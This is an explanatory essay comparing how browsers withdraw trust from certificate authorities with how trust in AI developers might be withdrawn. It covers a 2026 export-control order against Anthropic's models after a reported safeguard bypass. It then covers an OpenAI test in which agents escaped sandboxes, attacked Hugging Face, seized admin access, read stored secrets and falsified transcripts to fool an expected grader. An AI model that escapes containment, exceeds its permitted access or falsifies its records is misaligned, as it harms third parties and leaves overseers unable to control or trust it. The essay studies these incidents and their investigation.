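*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security company Fox-IT's investigation of a breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that also supplied certificates for government services. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after restoring an automated check that had stopped working. It cancelled the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm and, by the end of the month, believed it had contained the problem.

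The Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar had failed to revoke a fraudulent certificate for Google's websites. For weeks, somebody used the certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August 2011, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's own certificates.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so a clean log didn't prove that no other false certificates existed. A false certificate could also look just like a genuine one, so nobody could safely rely on the genuine ones either.

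Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons why Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar completely from its list of trusted certificate issuers. Attackers were using fraudulent DigiNotar certificates, nobody knew how many there were, and DigiNotar had known about some of them for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's security team thought the intruder hadn't reached them. Within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assessment, and Mozilla dropped the exemption.

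Another issuer, Comodo, had suffered a breach that March, and Fox-IT found the same intruder's signature at both companies. Comodo told Mozilla immediately and stayed on the list. Prompt reporting probably helped, but Comodo was also a much bigger issuer, and some readers of Mozilla's announcement suspected that its size had saved it.

DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post. Its parent company, VASCO, had claimed that the breach would have little material impact on DigiNotar's business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

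### A public record of certificates

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after the DigiNotar breach, gives outsiders a record that an issuer can't secretly edit. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends its details to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed period, typically a day. The issuer attaches the timestamps to the certificate, and browsers that enforce the system reject any certificate without enough of them.

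The logs are append-only, meaning that their operators can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. A log computes a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if the entry changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code remains, which it signs and publishes. Altering any old entry would change that final code. To prove that one certificate is among a million, the log needs to supply only about

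log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

hashes, so checking is cheap. A dishonest log could still show different versions to different people, but they would discover this if they compared the signed codes.

Companies and volunteers run programs called monitors, which search the logs for new certificates. If one appears for the bank's domain, the monitor alerts the bank, which knows whether it ordered one. The browser rejects certificates that aren't logged, so an attacker who wants to use a false certificate has to log it, where the bank may see it. Feisty Duck, a security publisher, reported in April 2018 that logging had become mandatory.

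A log entry proves only that somebody recorded the certificate, not that the issuer checked the applicant properly or that the website is safe. A fraudster who registers a misspelling of the bank's name can get a valid certificate for it. The logs also help only if somebody reads them and acts. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes a certificate that the issuer Fina should never have issued but that remained valid for months. It adds that nobody can tell afterwards what such a certificate was used for, and that attackers can search the same logs for issuers with poor records.

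### Symantec's staged removal

Symantec was much harder to remove than DigiNotar. It owned VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and other brands, and in January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. In January 2017 a public post drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. Symantec first reported 127 improper certificates, but the number grew to at least 30,000 as Google kept asking questions. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision.

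Rejecting all of Symantec's certificates at once would have filled the web with error messages, and Google feared that this would teach people to ignore security warnings. In March 2017 it proposed three penalties instead:

- Chrome would accept existing Symantec certificates only up to a maximum lifetime, which would shrink over successive releases from 33 months to 9.
- New Symantec certificates could last no more than nine months.
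- Symantec's Extended Validation certificates would lose their special status for at least a year. Issuers sell these at a higher price after checking a company's legal identity, and Chrome displayed the company's name in the address bar.

Each of these measures resembles something a nervous repo lender might do. Shortening certificate lifetimes is like making shorter loans, because it limits how long a browser can rely on a bad certificate. Removing the special status is like still accepting a bond but no longer treating it as top quality.

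Google dropped the nine-month limit and the loss of special status in a revised plan that May, after objections from website owners and a meeting with Symantec. Markham (2017), in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, reproduces the new version, which required independent companies to take over Symantec's issuing. A certificate could last up to 39 months, then the limit for every issuer, if these companies checked the customer from scratch, but only 13 months if they reused Symantec's old checks. The maximum lifetime was therefore cut by two thirds only for certificates that still depended on Symantec's word.

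Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) kept the 13-month limit and set the final dates. By then Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to another issuer, DigiCert.

| Date | What Chrome stopped trusting |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Any certificate issued by Symantec's old system after this date |
| About 17 April 2018 | Certificates Symantec issued before 1 June 2016 |
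| About 23 October 2018 | Nearly everything else from the old system |

*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) explains that the 2016 date matters because Symantec had to log all its certificates from then on. Symantec issued the certificates before and after that date, but outsiders could look for mistakes only in the logged ones, which browsers trusted for six months longer.

Google carried out the plan much as announced. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, it applied the last step to a small share of Chrome users first, then to everyone over several weeks, to give owners who had missed the deadline time to fix their sites.

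Chrome either accepted or rejected each certificate, so only the total amount of trust fell gradually. One developer suggested showing increasingly serious warnings instead, but Google worried that the browser would still be sending private data over suspect connections. The slow schedule also meant that Chrome kept accepting the older certificates for longer. Markham had proposed rejecting those issued before June 2016 from 1 December 2017, but Google chose a date more than four months later, partly to avoid the holiday period, when many companies freeze changes to their websites. The final removal came 21 months after the public post. Symantec got that much time largely because it was big, but also because Google's complaints were about poor checking and supervision rather than a known attack on users like the one in Iran.

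### eMudhra in October 2026

Browser makers have since refined the method. In the Symantec case, Chrome relied on the issue date written in each certificate, which a dishonest issuer could falsify. It can now use the timestamp from the public logs instead. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) applied this to Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, two issuers that had repeatedly broken rules and failed to keep promises to improve. Chrome rejected their certificates if the first log timestamp was later than 31 July 2025 and continued to trust older ones.

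The latest case combined an emergency with a staged withdrawal. On 17 October 2026, a researcher told Google that eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian issuer, were easy to guess. One of them should have been a random 384-bit number but was the number four, according to Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Anyone who worked out a key could impersonate any website. Chrome blocked the eight keys without requiring users to update or restart their browsers, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

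eMudhra blamed a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse, as Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports. Google wanted to know how the company had generated and handled its other keys. Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) states that eMudhra hadn't convincingly shown that the danger stopped at the eight known keys. Google had already decided to remove one of eMudhra's two roots entirely. For the other, it set a cut-off of 16 November, so certificates logged by then would keep working and later ones would not. Nobody had shown that the second root was faulty. Google refused new certificates from it because the company's answers weren't good enough.

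eMudhra's board decided on 22 October to leave the web certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026). Its shares fell 20% that day, as Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026) reports. The lost revenue can't explain a fall that large. Since eMudhra also sells electronic signatures and identity checks, investors may have expected customers to doubt those too.

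Browser makers also withdraw trust when no issuer has done anything wrong. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting issuers' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to stronger cryptography. Routine deadlines like these partly solve the problem that Bouvard and colleagues identified in bank supervision, where an unusual step by the regulator is itself bad news. A website owner who has to replace a certificate because of such a deadline has no reason to panic about the issuer.

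### Which of these conditions AI has

A few browser makers can withdraw trust from a certificate issuer for nearly everyone. Google's 2017 plan for Symantec listed four root stores (lists of trusted issuers) that mattered to Chrome, run by Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google. When these companies drop an issuer, their users are protected without having to do anything. One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement objected that no organisation should be "judge, jury and executioner". Mozilla's Daniel Veditz answered that issuers have no right to a place on the list and that users can choose another browser. The objection has some force, especially because Google also issues certificates. AI has no equivalent gatekeeper. The cloud companies that resell models come closest, but some own stakes in the developers or build rival models. A government can order a model off the market, but it can't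 change the permissions of every customer's agents the way a browser maker can change its root store.

Website owners can also buy a replacement certificate from many other issuers, and most visitors won't notice the change. This condition partly holds for AI, because customers have some choice of developers. But two models can behave differently on the same task, so a company that switches has to test its systems again.

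Browser makers and issuers share detailed published rules, and it is often clear when an issuer has broken one. In July 2026 the issuer HARICA found that it had issued certificates that violated its own stated policy. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told customers to replace the certificates quickly, because the industry's rules required HARICA to cancel them within five days. AI developers publish safety frameworks too, but each writes its own and can revise it, so a customer can't hold them all to one standard.

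AI developers usually keep their test results and incident logs on their own computers, as DigiNotar did with its logs, so few records are outside their control. They could use tamper-evident records like those for certificates, but even a complete public record would achieve less for AI, because a bank knows at once whether it ordered a certificate, while nobody can tell as directly from a logged safety test whether a model is safe.

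AI customers could still set expiry dates like those on certificates, without waiting for a gatekeeper. A hospital might approve a model for three months instead of a year, and lengthen the period as the developer's claims hold up. If the developer misbehaved, the hospital could refuse new uses immediately and let existing ones run until their approval expired, unless the fault was dangerous enough to stop them all. Three-month approvals would require four reviews a year instead of one, which a large hospital could probably manage more easily than a small clinic.

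## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market within hours, using export controls that it had never before applied to the use of an AI model. Browser makers, by contrast, usually withdraw trust from certificate authorities under published rules, on dates that website owners can plan for. Both AI models were back within three weeks, but officials, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about whether any safety claim had failed.

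| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again |
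| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What Anthropic had claimed

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.2 versions. Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release, so it offered Mythos only to organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fable came with classifiers that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

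Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives some evidence that the classifiers worked. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. An unnamed partner also sent Fable harmful requests about cyberattacks using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. But Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

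Anthropic claimed that a bypass of the classifiers would either unlock very little or be slow and expensive to produce. It never claimed that a bypass was impossible. A narrow bypass two days later was consistent with this, although an official who had read only that Fable was "safe for general use" might have expected stronger protection.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way to make Fable do some security work that the classifiers should have stopped, and Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

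Other accounts differ. The Financial Times, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Jassy raised only general concerns about advanced models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

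An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

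Lutnick seems to have wanted the order to make the model unavailable. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### How serious the bypass was

That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration found a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several of the weaker models Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

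Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so the company had picked its own reviewer. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their number is weaker evidence than it appears, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

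But a harmless demonstration doesn't prove that the bypass was harmless. Mowshowitz illustrates this objection with a bear that has escaped its cage but has only eaten two flowers so far. He doesn't think the objection applies to Fable, and he proposes an experiment to settle the matter. Testers would use the bypass to get Fable's help in attacking real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. If Fable helped them no more than the weaker models did, the bypass would be giving attackers nothing new. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't settle the matter because it used the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find.

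After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such bypasses from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score 0.

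A developer doesn't settle a dispute by writing a severity scale just afterward and scoring well on it. Still, it makes sense to compare what a bypass allows with what attackers can already do. A bypass that gets a model to find a software flaw can be serious one year and trivial a few years later, once every scanner finds that flaw.

### What the government disclosed

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but didn't describe the bypass. David Sacks, an administration adviser, gave a fuller account on X, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.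 He said the administration had acted "reluctantly".

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

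Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. If the evaluation began with Amazon's warning, the government completed it in about a day. The government also had a chance to object before Fable's release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and had approved it, while Axios's source said only that the government hadn't objected.

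### Whether export law covered the models

Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Commerce can do this in a private letter to one company, without first publishing a rule.

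The most doubtful step is treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. The user sends a request and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau said that remote use of software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it.

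Commerce might reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under the rules, a company can give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without it counting as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

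The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the order covered a British engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in the world.

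Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order more defensible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. On this theory, the legality of banning all foreign access would depend partly on the same disputed safety claim, that Anthropic's classifiers could hold those answers back. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

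Legion, a legal technology startup that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Officials may have seen a real danger even if the order's legal basis was weak, and they may have stretched export law because they had no law written for the purpose. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

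### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Mythos became available again before Fable. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Restoring Mythos first is odd if the problem was Fable's classifiers, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos. The government was evidently relying on its knowledge of who would use the model.

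Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Lutnick cited: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement adds some promises and describes the technical work.

| What Anthropic offered | Evidence or promise | Who can check it |
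|---|---|---|
| Tests in which weaker models matched Fable's results | Evidence | Anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models |
| A new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time | Evidence about one technique | CAISI, which tested the new safeguards |
| CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards | Outside evidence, reported by Anthropic | CAISI |
| Finding risks and reporting misuse | Promise | The government, but only partly, since Anthropic sees the misuse first |
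| Early access to new models and their safeguards | Promise that would produce evidence | Government testers, before each major release |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Promise | The government |

The 99% figure needs some care. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

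Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure measures only how the classifier handles one known technique, not how it would handle techniques that nobody has reported. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

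CAISI's opinion is the most interesting because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's tests support Anthropic's launch claims better than they support the order, and the new classifier can't be the only reason Commerce lifted it.

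### Why the government acted

One explanation is that officials responded sensibly to a failed assurance. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that stopping access first and settling the technical facts later was the cautious course. Foreign regulators reasoned similarly when they grounded the 737 MAX. Anthropic had spent months warning people about the abilities Fable's classifiers were supposed to contain, so it had little reason to be surprised when officials took a reported flaw in them seriously. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no jailbreak, says Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued its case.

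This explanation supports a short pause for Fable. It is a weaker reason to take Mythos away from organisations that were using it to repair their software, or to bar foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem.

Those who call the order an overreaction point out that weaker models could do the same things and stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't reach the bar set by Mythos. This answer is coherent, since a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. But it depends on attackers being able to reach the greater capability through this particular hole, and the published results contain no evidence that they could.

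Others suspect that the order had more to do with earlier quarrels. In February the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later ruled against the February measures, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind them "slim". Anthropic had taken a separate, narrower case about a different Pentagon rule to a federal appeals court in Washington, and the ruling didn't decide that case, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

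Access to Mythos was also in dispute. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the National Security Agency was already pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

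The quarrel over the list explains why the order covered Mythos, why its restrictions depended on nationality and why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, none of which Amazon's report explains. The quarrel also involved a security concern, but a different one from a fault in Fable's classifiers. Hostility to Anthropic can't explain everything, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month. Anthropic, however, received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request. Most likely, Amazon's warning determined when the order came and earlier distrust made the response harsher, but the evidence is circumstantial.

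### Evidence or negotiation

In repo terms, the haircut on Fable's safety claims rose from almost zero to 100% in a day and fell back in 19 days. One government department, rather than customers, imposed it. The order applied even to customers who would have kept using the model, and one went to court to regain access. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how customers behave when they lose trust in a developer. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

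Some customers lost confidence in American suppliers because of political risk, which no safety test of Fable could address. Mowshowitz quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert, who told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers for this reason.

Anthropic made its main argument about the bypass, that other models could do the same, before Lutnick's letter arrived. The argument didn't persuade officials then, and talks were at an impasse four days later. By 30 June, three things had changed: government researchers had tested the safeguards, Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, and it had promised to cooperate on future models. The tests and the block are evidence about Fable, but the promises have no bearing on whether its classifiers work, so the reinstatement was at least partly political.

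Both sides also had reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the threat of another shutdown could disrupt the sale (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Rozenshtein adds that a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

The evidence was probably necessary, since officials would have found it awkward to restore the model before the reported flaw was fixed. But it wasn't enough by itself, and little of it was in a form that a hospital or a foreign government could assess for itself. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A customer deciding in July whether to depend on Fable had to judge the classifiers and guess how long the controls would stay lifted.

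## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and its investigation

In the dispute over Fable 5, nobody showed that the reported bypass had hurt anyone. A month later, OpenAI's models did break into another company's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack. Almost all the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers. The company invited outside investigators but limited their questions and could cut what they wrote.

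### The break-in and the warnings before it

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI reports that the test involved two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased research model trained to keep working on a problem for a very long time.

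Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of them have never been solved by any model. When agents began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code inside its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

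Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. It told the public on 21 July.

Anyone who trusted OpenAI to contain its unreleased models was relying on claims about isolation, monitoring and quick detection. The isolation failed, and the monitoring was incomplete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from 18 August, explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI also failed to detect the incident quickly, even though its staff had received several warnings.

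| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents kept using message boards in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |

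Agents regained internet access within two days of the rebuild, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls "another undetected breakout". OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true, a better alarm wouldn't have corrected the decision made on 27 June, when the people who answered an alarm let the test continue.

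### How the outside investigators worked

OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune (2026) gives their lengths as 91 and 37 pages.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted API credits (free use of OpenAI's models) and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

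The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which yielded more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at one million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the records and pick out passages for human checking.

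On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was a poor guide to how many agents joined the attack, because it left out agents that only used the message board. In its draft reports, METR pointed out these gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

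METR then tested whether this set was complete. It took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for a claim like that. If 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, the chance of drawing none of them would be

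0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

But the sample could easily miss something rarer. If missing agents wrote 0.5% of the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files, or about 315, there would be a 61% chance that none of those messages turned up in the sample.

On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a basic misunderstanding. They had thought a recurring word on the board was the name of a project phase, but it was part of the name of an agent that turned out to be one of the main organisers. Other mistakes of this kind could easily have survived a six-day investigation.

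### What they couldn't examine

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the other, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. METR found that impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat, which shifts a little of the blame from OpenAI to the people who built the test.

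According to The Decoder, METR originally proposed to find out what motives lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreed questions left out training, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The question of a pattern had already come up. According to a July Reuters report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Finds Evidence It Failed to Monitor Other A.I. Agents*, OpenAI had discovered other escapes. California later sued OpenAI, alleging more than 80 losses of control during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

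OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible for explaining the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. That day may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging whether OpenAI can control its agents.

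METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. One noted cut concerns how the research model was trained and used, which an outsider would want to know to judge whether later models might behave the same way.

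These terms were still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, METR had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval under a nondisclosure agreement.

The investigators couldn't use the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. With access, METR could have given the model only solvable tasks, or told it that nobody would read its transcript, and seen whether it still attacked. Instead, the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from the agents' own writing.

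### Records that the agents had altered

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the record of an action didn't match what the agent had done. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents put a lot of work into defeating it.

Every falsification METR found was a small and obvious test. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful falsification would leave little to find. METR argues that if agents had gone on to falsify their records on a large scale, investigators would probably have seen some medium-sized attempts too. The argument is reasonable, but it can't rule out that the agents suddenly got better at it.

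The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. METR thinks they probably didn't, because they had little reason to and METR saw no successful attempts. But it can't be sure, just as Fox-IT couldn't be sure of DigiNotar's logs.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the investigators' warning that relying on AI could weaken their work. Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, but others favoured the agents it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this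 was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR didn't catch Sol lying, but it isn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI might not have wanted to send its records to a rival, but it could have run a downloadable one on its own machines.

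### The dispute over independence

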